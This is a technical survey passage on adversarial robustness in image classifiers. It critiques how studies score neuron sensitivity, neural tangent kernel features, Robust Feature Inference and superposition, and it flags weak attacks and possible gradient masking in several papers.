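Adversarial training helps much less at larger budgets. In layer 13, the standard network's ratio is about ten times the adversarially trained network's at 1/255 but less than three times at 8/255, because the adversarially trained network's ratio grows almost in proportion to the budget while the standard network's levels off. Zhang and colleagues attribute the levelling off to noise removal by the intermediate layers. Activations may also have a limited range, so that they can't change much more once a cat picture produces activations typical of an aeroplane. The standard network's accuracy had already fallen to 2.5% at 4/255.

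Zhang and colleagues also wrongly conclude that ReLU amplifies the error. They base this on the ratios, which jump after each ReLU, from 1.88 to 15.83 in layer 13 of the standard network at 8/255. But ReLU cannot enlarge the difference between two numbers. For example, 3 and −2 differ by 5 before ReLU and by 3 after it. The ratio rises because ReLU sets much of the clean activation to zero, which shrinks the denominator. A channel that is almost inactive on a clean picture can therefore get a very large ratio from a modest change.

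### Sensitivity at different depths

Perturbations generally change activations more in deeper layers. In the standard VGG-16, the ratio under PGD rises from layer to layer. In the adversarially trained copy, it rises more slowly and falls in the last convolutional layer. Which channels are most sensitive also depends more on the attack's target class in deeper layers. When Zhang and colleagues ran attacks towards ten target classes, the attacks affected largely the same channels in early layers but different ones in late layers.

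Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, found a similar pattern in a vision transformer. This kind of network cuts the picture into patches. Its attention blocks exchange information between patches, and its MLP blocks process each patch separately. For each neuron j they compute an importance

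Iⱼ = Σ aᵢⱼ · gᵢⱼ,

where i runs over patches, a is the activation and g is the gradient with respect to it. They list the most important neurons for a clean picture and for its perturbed version, and count as "adversarial" those that appear only on the perturbed list. With lists of the top 2%, the adversarial share was low in the first three of twelve layers, 30–40% in the middle and 60–70% in the late layers, before a sharp drop in the last one. The MLP blocks changed earlier and more strongly than the attention blocks.

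The figures for late layers are hard to interpret. The attack altered each picture until its final representation matched a different picture's, so late layers changed a lot by design. The count also lacks a baseline, such as the turnover between two clean pictures of the same class or under random noise. The score measures changes in rank, so a neuron that moves from just outside the top 2% to just inside it counts as much as one that moves up from the bottom.

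Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, studied ordinary corruptions such as noise and fog in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They divide the change in a channel by the change in the picture:

‖P(x) − P(h(x))‖ / ‖x − h(x)‖,

where P(x) is the channel's output and h(x) is the corrupted picture. A channel is "γ-robust" if the average is below a threshold γ. The share of γ-robust features shrank with depth at each threshold they compared. But the score requires no usefulness at all, so a channel that always outputs the same value would be perfectly robust. As with a perturbation budget, the choice of γ alone creates the division into robust and non-robust features.

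### How much the prediction depends on a unit

*One Neuron to Fool Them All* takes the opposite approach. Its score is how far a penultimate neuron's activation must move to flip the prediction:

Δ(i, x) = (l_y − l_c) / (w_{i,c} − w_{i,y}),

where y is the correct class, c is a competing class, l stands for the class scores and w for the neuron's outgoing weights. A low value means that the prediction depends strongly on the neuron.

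This score and neuron sensitivity can rank the same neurons in opposite orders. Suppose the correct class leads by 6 on some picture, and an attack on the picture raises three neurons as follows:

| Neuron | Change under attack | Weight difference | Change needed to flip the prediction | Reduction in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| R | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

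Ranked by how much they change under attack, the neurons are P, R and Q, from most to least sensitive. Ranking them by the change needed to flip the prediction reverses the order. R is second in both rankings but accounts for most of the fall in the predicted class's lead. Each neuron lowers the lead by its change multiplied by its weight difference, so neither factor alone identifies the neurons responsible. Together, the three lower the lead by 6.5, which flips the prediction.

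*One Neuron to Fool Them All* plots scaled values of Δ for VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 and finds similar distributions after standard and adversarial training. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that attacks can move units much farther in standard networks than in adversarially trained ones. Together, these results suggest that adversarial training mostly changes how easily the image can move a feature, and has less effect on how strongly the prediction depends on any one feature. However, the results come from different architectures and datasets, and nobody seems to have measured both quantities on the same pair of networks.

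The paper also uses the score to build an attack. The attack computes what the network would output if one neuron moved by Δ, then searches for a perturbed picture that produces this output. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, targeting the most sensitive neuron fooled the standard network on 34.1% of pictures. Trying each of the 16 most sensitive neurons in turn fooled it on 99.9%, as many as PGD did. For the network adversarially trained in the same norm, these two methods fooled it on 15.7% and 47.9% of pictures, compared with 50.7% for PGD.

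These numbers do not show that moving one neuron is enough, because the search only has to match the output and can do so by moving any of the 512 neurons. This is consistent with the paper's own results. Attacks aimed at about a hundred neurons still found adversarial examples, even though those neurons hardly vary across the dataset and are unlikely ever to move by Δ.

The same attack reveals a problem with the paper's proposed training method, which penalises large weight differences and large contributions from single neurons. The resulting network kept a clean accuracy of 92.9%, and PGD succeeded on only 49.5% of pictures, about as few as against the adversarially trained network. But the 16-neuron attack succeeded on 66.9%, even though it should be weaker than PGD. This suggests gradient masking, so the network is less robust than its PGD result implies.

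Another way to measure a network's dependence on a channel is to delete it. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) set one channel at a time to zero and counted how many correct labels changed on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In a standard AlexNet, an early convolutional network, deleting a texture-detecting channel changed almost twice as many texture-based labels as shape-based ones. In the adversarially trained AlexNet, the two counts were about equal.

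Chen and colleagues identified texture detectors by comparing the region where a channel is active with regions that people had labelled, dividing the area the two regions share by the area they cover together. By this measure, the adversarially trained version of GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors. Adversarially trained channels also matched fewer concepts each, with an average of 22.43 against 26.07 for standard channels. Chen and colleagues infer that adversarial inputs have strictly less room to cause errors, but a count over natural photographs doesn't limit what a deliberate perturbation can do. They also claim that adversarial training makes the filters smoother. Average roughness fell by more than a third in AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but it rose slightly in ResNet-50.

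### Testing whether sensitive units cause the errors

None of these comparisons shows that sensitive units make a network vulnerable. Adversarial training lowers sensitivity and raises robust accuracy, but it changes every weight in the network, so the two effects could arise separately. Within a single network, Zhang and colleagues multiplied each penultimate-layer neuron's activation on adversarial pictures by its weight for the wrong class. The ranking of neurons by this product had an average correlation of 0.428 with their ranking by sensitivity. Part of this correlation follows by definition, since a neuron whose activation is raised by the attack has a high activation on adversarial pictures.

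Multiplying the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of channels by about 0.7 destroyed the standard network's accuracy on clean images, while doing the same to an equal number of other channels had little effect. The sensitive channels therefore seem to be useful, as the theory of useful non-robust features predicts. However, channels with large activations tend to have higher raw sensitivity, and shrinking large activations disturbs a network more, whatever they encode. With a milder factor of 0.95, clean accuracy was about the same whichever group was damped, and the network was somewhat more robust when the sensitive channels were damped.

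Stabilising the channels during training is a better test. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training for the difference between a channel's activations on clean and adversarial pictures. They applied it to the last six convolutional layers and varied which channels it covered:

| Channels with the penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training only) | 85.1% | 37.4% |
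| Most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% |
| Random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| All | 85.2% | 37.9% |

The comparison with the random group shows that the choice of channels matters as well as the penalty. This is reasonable evidence that sensitivity contributes to vulnerability, but the gain over adversarial training alone is only 2.2 percentage points. The PGD attack used ten steps. There were also small gains against two attacks that need no gradients, but Zhang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which postdates the first version of their paper.

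Penalising sensitivity to random noise is riskier. In *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020) score a neuron by its average change under random perturbations of a fixed ℓ2 length, divided by that length and by the neuron's mean activation. For a linear feature of a CIFAR-10 image, a random perturbation typically has about 1/55 of the effect of the worst one of the same length (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072, the number of pixel values). The penalty could therefore leave neurons sensitive to rare, damaging directions. Fidel and colleagues say they want to flatten the loss gradients to make adversarial examples harder to find, which is close to describing gradient masking.

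In *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, pruning the 20% of penultimate-layer neurons with the lowest Δ cut accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Pruning nearly half of the neurons, starting with the highest Δ, made almost no difference. The paper presents this as evidence against dividing features into robust and useful ones. But a low Δ picks out neurons with large weight differences, so pruning them removes the neurons the classifier relies on most, which should hurt it whether or not they are robust.

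Yang and colleagues ran a similar test for corruptions. They kept either the more robust or the less robust half of the channels in ResNet-18's first stage, set the others to zero, and trained a new linear classifier on clean pictures. When they kept the more robust half, accuracy fell less from clean to corrupted pictures across 15 types of corruption. This supports a causal role for those channels, but only under corruption.

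Robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks can move in opposite directions, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, found when they intervened on class selectivity. A unit's selectivity is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its mean activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean over the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. Selectivity is not the same as usefulness, since a unit that separates animals from vehicles can be informative with a low score.

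Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to minimise the usual loss minus α times the average selectivity, so a positive α raises selectivity and a negative one lowers it. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18 at each setting on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. Lowering selectivity made the networks more robust to average-case perturbations such as noise and blur, raising accuracy on corrupted pictures from 13.5% to 17%. But more selective networks were more robust to worst-case perturbations from FGSM and PGD. Training for robustness also changed selectivity. Adversarial training with PGD raised it, once Leavitt and Morcos excluded units that had stopped activating, and a training method that improves robustness to corruptions lowered it.

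They explain the trade-off by how consistently an attack can move the units. In less selective networks, the size of each unit's gradient with respect to the image varies less, relative to its average, across images and units, so an attack can rely on moving many units at once. Their early-layer activations also vary along more independent directions, and adversarial perturbations spread over more of these directions than corruptions do. In highly selective networks, many units respond strongly to only a few kinds of image, so an attack has fewer units to exploit on any one image.

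The attacks in this experiment were not very strong. PGD took steps of 0.0001 with a budget of 16/255, so 40 steps from the clean image can use only about a sixteenth of the budget. To check for gradient masking, Leavitt and Morcos made adversarial examples on networks trained without the selectivity term and tested them on networks trained with it. The selective networks again did better at high intensities. But examples made for one network are usually weaker against another, so this check would miss vulnerabilities that only a direct attack on the selective networks could find.

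Because Leavitt and Morcos set α themselves, they can attribute the change in accuracy under these attacks to the added training term, but not to selectivity alone. The term also changed clean accuracy and how strongly the output responds to small changes in the image. Their explanation has weaker support than the effect, because they measured gradient variability and the number of directions without manipulating either. A direct test would change the number of directions while holding selectivity fixed.

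## Scores for directions: kernel eigenvectors and feature covariance

A single neuron may mix a robust signal with a fragile one, and scoring directions instead of neurons can separate them. Two lines of research use an eigendecomposition to choose which directions to score. An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. An n-by-n symmetric matrix has n perpendicular eigenvectors, which together span the space and can be ranked by eigenvalue.

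The list of directions depends on which matrix is decomposed. Tsilivis and Kempe decompose a kernel matrix that compares training images by how the network learns from them. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) decompose the covariance matrix of the penultimate layer's activations in *Robust Feature Inference*.

### The neural tangent kernel

When training adjusts a network's parameters to change its output on one picture, the outputs on other pictures change too. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures this side effect. For two pictures x and x′ it is

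Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′),

where ∇_θ f(x) lists how fast the output on x changes with each parameter. For a linear network f(x) = θ · x, that list is the picture itself, so the kernel is the ordinary dot product of the two pictures. For a deep network, the kernel is a measure of similarity that depends on the architecture.

Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, derive the kernel from gradient descent. With a squared loss, one small training step changes the output on any picture x by about

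−η Σ_j Θ(x, x_j) · (f(x_j) − y_j),

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the training pictures x_j and their labels y_j. Suppose the output is too low on one picture of a car. That picture's term raises the output on the car, and also on every other picture that has a positive kernel value with it.

In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training, because the gradients depend on the parameters. But if the layers are infinitely wide, the starting parameters suitable and the learning rate small, the kernel stays fixed. Researchers call this the lazy regime. The fully trained network then has an exact formula:

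f(x) = Θ(x, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y.

Here X stands for the n training pictures and Y for their labels. Θ(X, X) is the n-by-n table of kernel values between training pictures, and Θ(x, X) is the list of kernel values between x and each training picture.

### From eigenvectors to features

Tsilivis and Kempe split this formula into a sum. If the table Θ(X, X) has eigenvectors v_i (of length one) and eigenvalues λ_i, its inverse has the same eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1/λ_i. Substituting this into the formula gives f(x) = Σ f_i(x), with

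f_i(x) = (1/λ_i) · (Θ(x, X) · v_i) · (v_i · Y).

Each f_i maps a picture to a number, so it fits the definition of a feature, and the features add up exactly to the network's output.

Suppose there are only two training pictures, a car labelled +1 and an aeroplane labelled −1, and each has a kernel value of 2 with itself and 1 with the other. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1. The labels have no component along the first eigenvector, so its feature is zero on every picture. The second eigenvector's feature is Θ(x, car) − Θ(x, aeroplane), which is positive when x is more similar to the car.

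For a linear network, these features are projections onto the same singular vectors that Goh scored. The kernel extends that analysis to nonlinear networks.

The formula also shows why the scores should be computed on held-out pictures. On the training pictures, f_i takes the values v_i · (v_i · Y), so after rescaling to a mean square of one, its correlation with the labels is |v_i · Y|/√n. This is never negative, so even a feature that fits only noise looks useful on the training set. The squares of these correlations add up to 1 over all n features, so at most 25 features can have a training correlation of 0.2 or more. With 10,000 training pictures there are 10,000 features, so nearly all of them must be weak predictors on their own.

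### Usefulness and robustness of the first 100 features

Tsilivis and Kempe computed these features for classifying MNIST's handwritten digits into ten classes and for telling cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. They used the kernels of seven architectures: fully connected networks with one to five layers and convolutional networks with one or two. A feature's usefulness was its accuracy on held-out images. Its robustness was its accuracy after an FGSM attack on that feature alone, which avoids the error of attacking the whole network and recording the effect on each feature. The attack's ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

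They plotted the 100 features with the largest eigenvalues, with robustness on the horizontal axis and usefulness on the vertical one. Many features are at the upper left, which means they predict the label on clean pictures but fail under attack. The features with the very largest eigenvalues tend to be robust. The plots and the top five features change little between architectures on the same dataset. For one picture of a car, the fourth feature seemed to capture its dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. The useful features with little robustness looked like random noise.

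The link between eigenvalue and robustness follows partly from the formula, which divides each feature by λ_i. Singh and colleagues prove, under a smoothness assumption, that a small perturbation changes f_i by at most a constant divided by λ_i. Standardising the feature doesn't remove this dependence, because the factor v_i · Y cancels and 1/λ_i remains. This upper bound implies that features with large eigenvalues change little, but it doesn't establish whether features with small eigenvalues are fragile. Singh and colleagues' numerical check used a one-layer linear network on artificial data with 100 dimensions.

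FGSM takes only one step, so the robustness scores are optimistic, and points in the plots may belong further to the left. Many useful features would still have little robustness if the scores were corrected. The robustness of the top features is less certain, because Tsilivis and Kempe scored single features with FGSM only. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single gradient step can fool a whole network of this kind, one that is very wide and in the lazy regime, even when it generalises well. But that result concerns the network's output, and a particular feature may curve more sharply.

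Cagnetta and colleagues, whose lecture notes share both authors with the 2022 paper, write that the features can be split into robust and non-robust ones. The paper gives weaker support for this split. It marks regions of the plots with coloured boxes that it calls arbitrary, and it reports no test for a gap between groups. The plots also cover only 100 features, all at one budget, so they don't show critical radii.

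There is better evidence that kernel features are relevant to real networks, at least very wide ones. Tsilivis and Kempe trained two-layer networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units at a small learning rate, then attacked them with perturbations computed from only the kernel and the training data. These perturbations lowered accuracy about as much as ones computed from the networks themselves, eventually to 0%.

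### Keeping only the robust features

If a network's output is a sum of features, deleting the fragile ones might make it more robust. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this in an appendix. They ranked the features by accuracy under attack, kept the r most robust ones with their original eigenvalues, and measured the resulting classifier's accuracy as r grew. They attacked it with FGSM and ten-step PGD, and also with perturbations computed for the full kernel.

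For cars and aeroplanes, keeping only the most robust features gave some robustness, which was highest at an intermediate r. On MNIST, no choice of r gave a robust classifier with non-trivial accuracy, even though the dataset is easy. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the robust features of standard models are unlikely to be enough for robust classification.

This failure is consistent with the inequality for sums of worst cases, which applies only when each feature has positive robust usefulness and then guarantees that their sum does too. Tsilivis and Kempe define robustness by accuracy, and a feature can meet their definition even if it is wrong on most attacked pictures, so their robust features may not meet the inequality's condition. A positive average also does not guarantee high accuracy. If y times the score is +10 on a fifth of the attacked pictures and −1 on the rest, it averages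 +1.2, but the classifier is right only 20% of the time. The optimistic FGSM scores may also have caused some fragile features to count as robust.

### How adversarial training changes the kernel

The fixed kernel describes an idealised network. Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether the lazy regime is relevant to networks used in practice, whose kernels change rapidly early in training. One can still compute such a network's kernel from its current parameters and track it over time.

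Tsilivis and Kempe did this for a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, after both standard training and adversarial training with 20-step PGD at 8/255. To compare kernels from two moments, they flattened each table of kernel values into one long vector and took one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The distance is zero if one kernel is a multiple of the other, so it measures rotation and ignores scale. They also measured concentration on the top 20 eigenvalues:

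Σ_{i ≤ 20} λ_i² / Σ_i λ_i².

Under both standard and adversarial training, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed down. Under adversarial training it rotated further but settled much earlier. It also grew far less, ending up orders of magnitude smaller than the standard network's kernel. Concentration on the top 20 eigenvalues was clearly higher under adversarial training and stayed higher. The space of the top 20 eigenvectors also rotated more than under standard training.

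These measurements support the view that adversarial training both changes features and reweights them. The top eigenvectors rotate, which means that the features themselves change, as the attacks on single ImageNet units by Guo and colleagues also indicate. Concentration rises, which means that the strongest features gain weight relative to the others. The claim that the network comes to depend on its most robust features is an inference. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the top features are the robust ones in fixed kernels, but they did not attack the features of the adversarially trained kernel one by one.

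One exception was adversarial training with FGSM on MNIST, where concentration fell below its level under standard training. This still fits their interpretation, because they suspect catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a one-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks.

A later paper, *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), tracked the kernel of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), cutting the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. The kernel hardly changed between about epoch 10 and epoch 100, then changed sharply after the first cut. Tsilivis and Kempe kept the learning rate constant, so their experiment could not have shown this second phase of change.

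Adversarial training seems to matter less for robustness in the first phase than in the second. Li and colleagues found that standard and adversarial training led to nearly the same kernel in the first phase but very different ones in the second. When they trained a network on clean pictures for the first 100 epochs and adversarially after that, it ended up about as accurate and robust as one trained adversarially throughout, in 64% of the time. The similarity in the first phase seems to conflict with *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2022), which found that adversarial training quickly leads to a different kernel from standard training.

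The spread of the eigenvalues is also a poor substitute for robustness scores. Loo and colleagues found that robust networks had a higher effective rank, meaning more evenly spread eigenvalues, during the first 100 epochs. Li and colleagues saw the same early difference, but after the learning rate fell, networks from standard, FGSM and PGD training had similar effective ranks even though their robustness differed greatly.

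### Robust Feature Inference

Singh and colleagues apply the idea of deleting directions to ordinary trained networks. Their method, Robust Feature Inference (RFI), leaves the features alone and changes only the final layer. Let φ(x) be the vector of penultimate activations and β_c the final layer's weights for class c, so that the class score is β_c · φ(x). The matrix they decompose is

Σ = average over training pictures of φ(x) φ(x)ᵀ.

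They call it a covariance, although they do not subtract the mean. Its eigenvectors u_i are directions in the penultimate layer, and the eigenvalue λ_i is the mean square of the activation along u_i. Rotating the layer's axes also rotates the eigenvectors, so each feature u_i · φ(x) keeps its values. The features still depend on the scale of each neuron, because rescaling a single ReLU neuron generally changes the eigenvectors.

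The robustness of a feature f for class c is the average over pictures of

min over allowed δ of y_c · (β_c · f(x + δ)),

where y_c is the target value for the class and the budget ε is in the ℓ2 norm. This is robust usefulness with the final layer's weights included and no standardisation. Singh and colleagues consider features of the form f = Mφ, where M is a matrix that can keep some directions and delete others. They assume that the target equals the class score plus independent noise with variance at most σ², and that φ moves by at most L per unit of budget. Their theorem is then

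robustness ≥ β_cᵀ Σ M β_c − L · ε · ‖M‖ · ‖β_c‖ · √(σ² + β_cᵀ Σ β_c),

where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector.

The proof splits the robustness into its value on clean pictures and the reduction caused by the attack. The noise averages out of the clean value, which leaves exactly the first term. The attack moves φ by at most Lε. Applying M multiplies the size of that change by at most ‖M‖, and applying the weights β_c multiplies it by at most ‖β_c‖, so the class score changes by at most Lε‖M‖‖β_c‖. The target multiplies this change, and the square root is an upper limit on the target's average size.

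Now let M keep K eigenvectors and delete the rest. Then ‖M‖ = 1 whichever eigenvectors it keeps, so the damage term is the same for every choice, and only the clean term differs:

Σ λ_i (β_c · u_i)², summed over the directions kept.

This is why Singh and colleagues score each direction by λ_i (β_c · u_i)² and call the result its robustness score. The name is misleading because the score measures the direction's contribution on clean images. One of their corollaries shows that it equals their measure of how informative the direction is. The score does not measure how far an attack can move the activation, because the theorem assumes the same worst-case damage for every direction. For a deep network, L is also usually so large that the lower bound is far below zero.

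A layer with two directions shows when the score works and when it fails:

| Direction | Mean square λ | Weight β_c · u | Score λ (β_c · u)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| u₂ | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

With K = 1, RFI keeps u₁ and deletes u₂. Suppose a picture of class c has activations of 2 along u₁ and 0.5 along u₂, so its class score is 0.5 · 2 + 1 · 0.5 = 1.5. An attack that lowers both activations by 1 reduces this score to 0. Deleting u₂ lowers the initial score to 1, but the same attack then reduces it only to 0.5, so the deletion helps here.

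Suppose instead that the attack can lower the activation by 4 along u₁ but by only 0.1 along u₂. The full class score falls to −0.6. It falls to −1 with u₁ alone, but stays positive, at 0.4, with u₂ alone. RFI still keeps u₁, because the scores in the table are the same in both cases. The method therefore relies on the strongest directions already being hard to attack.

RFI selects the K best directions for each class, pools them, and projects every class's weights onto the pooled set. The modified network takes no longer to run. Singh and colleagues usually set K to the number of classes, because the eigenvalues drop sharply after that many. They link this drop to neural collapse, in which the penultimate activations of each class tend to gather around a single point late in training, leaving only about as many strong directions as there are classes. The drop is in variance, not robustness,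 so it does not by itself separate robust features from non-robust ones.

### How much the projection helps

The main tests used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with K = 10. Singh and colleagues ran PGD directly on the modified networks, with 40 steps for the ℓ∞ budget and 100 for the ℓ2 budget. TRADES, in the last row, is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed pictures. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after RFI:

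| Training | Clean pictures | PGD, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | PGD, ℓ2 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.28% → 88.53% | 1.02% → 4.35% | 0.39% → 9.73% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.53% → 83.22% | 42.20% → 43.29% | 54.61% → 55.03% |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 81.22% → 80.68% | 51.93% → 53.50% | 59.87% → 61.27% |

Across four kinds of adversarial training, the ℓ∞ gain was between 1.1 and 2.2 percentage points.

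These gains are hard to trust because they seem smaller than the errors in the attacks. Singh and colleagues also tested each network on perturbations computed for the other version. The perturbations computed for the modified PGD-trained network lowered the original's accuracy to 34.80%, while the direct attack on the original lowered it only to 42.20%. Singh and colleagues interpret this as evidence that RFI produces a stronger adversary. It also means that the direct attack missed many damaging perturbations, and the attack on the modified network may have missed some too.

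The largest gains reported for adversarially trained networks are probably an artefact of weak attacks. They appeared after temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by one fitted constant. This cannot change which class has the highest score, so it cannot make a network more robust. Yet for the scaled PGD-trained network, RFI seemed to raise accuracy under direct attack from 42.96% to 50.08%. Perturbations computed for the version without RFI lowered the accuracy of the version with RFI to 41.38%, so on these figures the gain disappears. A direct attack that is weaker than transferred perturbations is a typical symptom of gradient masking, although Singh and colleagues take the transfer results as a sign that RFI does not mask gradients.

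AutoAttack is a stricter test, and Singh and colleagues applied it to eight adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, four each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). It counts a picture as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail, so accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than accuracy under any one of those attacks. For three of the networks, however, the published figures show a higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under one of its attacks alone. In one of these cases, RFI appears to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.53% to 60.72%, but the modified network's accuracy under FAB, one of the four attacks, was 60.21%.

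The figures for the other five networks are consistent. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 improved from 49.25% to 50.75%. The remaining four changed by between −0.02 and +0.27 points with K equal to the number of classes. The 0.02-point loss was in the most robust CIFAR-10 model tested, at 67.31%. Searching for the best K turned that loss into a gain of 0.19 points, but such a search can also select noise.

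### Why deletion does little for a standard network

After its weak directions were deleted, the standard ResNet-18 still had almost no defence against attacks, while most of the adversarially trained networks improved slightly. The two results are compatible if the strong directions differ between the networks. In the standard network, the ten or so strong directions are enough for 88.53% accuracy on clean pictures, but an attack can still move the activations along them far enough to change nearly every answer. Deleting the weak directions also lowered clean accuracy by 6.75 points, so they were useful, much like the many weak predictors among the kernel features.

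In the PGD-trained network, the strong directions are already fairly robust to attack, and deleting the rest lowered clean accuracy by only 0.31 points. Activations hardly vary along those weak directions on clean images, but the covariance doesn't limit how far a perturbation can push them, so removing the weak directions weakens the attack slightly. This applies only to the last hidden layer. When Singh and colleagues projected the layer before it in the same way, accuracy under PGD fell from 42.20% to 36.06%.

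The MNIST experiment with kernel features supports the same conclusion. It is in one respect a stronger test, because Tsilivis and Kempe selected features by their measured accuracy under attack, while RFI selects them by their contribution on clean pictures. Neither rule produced a robust classifier from a standard model's features, apart from the partial success on cars and aeroplanes. Loo and colleagues did get robustness by starting from better features, those of the kernel from adversarial training, even when the training on top of it was standard.

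## Scores for dictionary features and the role of superposition

A layer never has more covariance eigenvectors than neurons, but a trained network may use more features than the layer has neurons. There are then too few neurons or eigenvectors for each feature to have its own, and a score for one of them may describe a mixture of features. Dictionary methods search for a larger set of directions that need not be orthogonal.

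### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons. The usual model treats the layer's activations as a weighted sum,

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k,

where v_i is the direction of feature i, with length one, and a_i is the feature's value on the current picture. A layer of n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions, so if k is larger than n, some directions must overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as most values are zero on any one picture. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in very small networks and found that vulnerability to attack rose along with the number of features per neuron. They were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks it explains.

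A neuron can respond to several unrelated things without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this also happens when features lie along perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons. In that case, a change of axes separates the features completely, whereas under superposition no set of perpendicular axes can.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to rebuild h from a few entries of a long list. Its encoder computes z = ReLU(W_enc h + b), which has more entries than the layer has neurons. Its decoder returns ĥ = Σ z_i d_i, where the d_i are the learned dictionary directions. Training minimises

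‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_i|,

and the second term pushes most entries to zero. Researchers can score each z_i like any other feature.

Dictionary entries are only candidates for the features that the network uses. Shi and colleagues cite autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their directions had hardly moved from their random starting values. A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several, so the scores depend on the choice of dictionary, just as they depend on the choice of axes.

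### How overlap activates the wrong feature

To read feature j, a later layer can project the activations onto v_j. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i).

The first term is the feature's own value and the second is interference from the others.

Suppose two neurons store three features: fur along (1, 0), wings along (0, 1) and wheels along (0.6, 0.8). The wheel readout is then 0.6 · fur + 0.8 · wings + wheels. To suppress the interference, the network subtracts 0.8 and applies a ReLU:

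| Picture | Fur | Wings | Wheels | Two neurons | Wheel readout | After subtraction and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bird | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Perturbed cat | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 | (1.3, 0.4) | 1.1 | 0.3 |

On clean pictures, only the car activates the wheel feature. The attack on the cat raises fur by 0.3 and wings by 0.4 and adds no wheel, but the wheel feature now responds more strongly to the cat than to the car. If wheels had their own third neuron, the same attack would leave that neuron at zero.

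An adversary can change a feature's readout more when the layer stores more features per neuron. If k feature directions are spread evenly over n neurons, a change of length 1 in the stored values can move any one readout by up to √(k/n). For 100 features in 20 neurons, that is about 2.2, compared with 1 when every feature has its own neuron.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on how the network encodes a feature, so the same feature could be robust in one arrangement and fragile in another. This complicates dividing features into robust and fragile ones, because part of a feature's fragility may come from the other features encoded alongside it rather than from the pattern it detects.

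Stevinson and colleagues tested the mechanism on networks that pass evidence for each class through a narrow layer. In small artificial tasks, the directions of PGD's perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many neurons as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with only two neurons before the final layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten neurons, the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Overlap between class directions is therefore enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it, as they acknowledge.

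### Which features adversarial training keeps in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks to compress 100 input values into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them:

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ W x + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction, with length about one if the network represents the feature and near zero if it drops it. The sum of squared weights divided by the number of neurons, ‖W‖²/n, is therefore roughly the number of features represented per neuron. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

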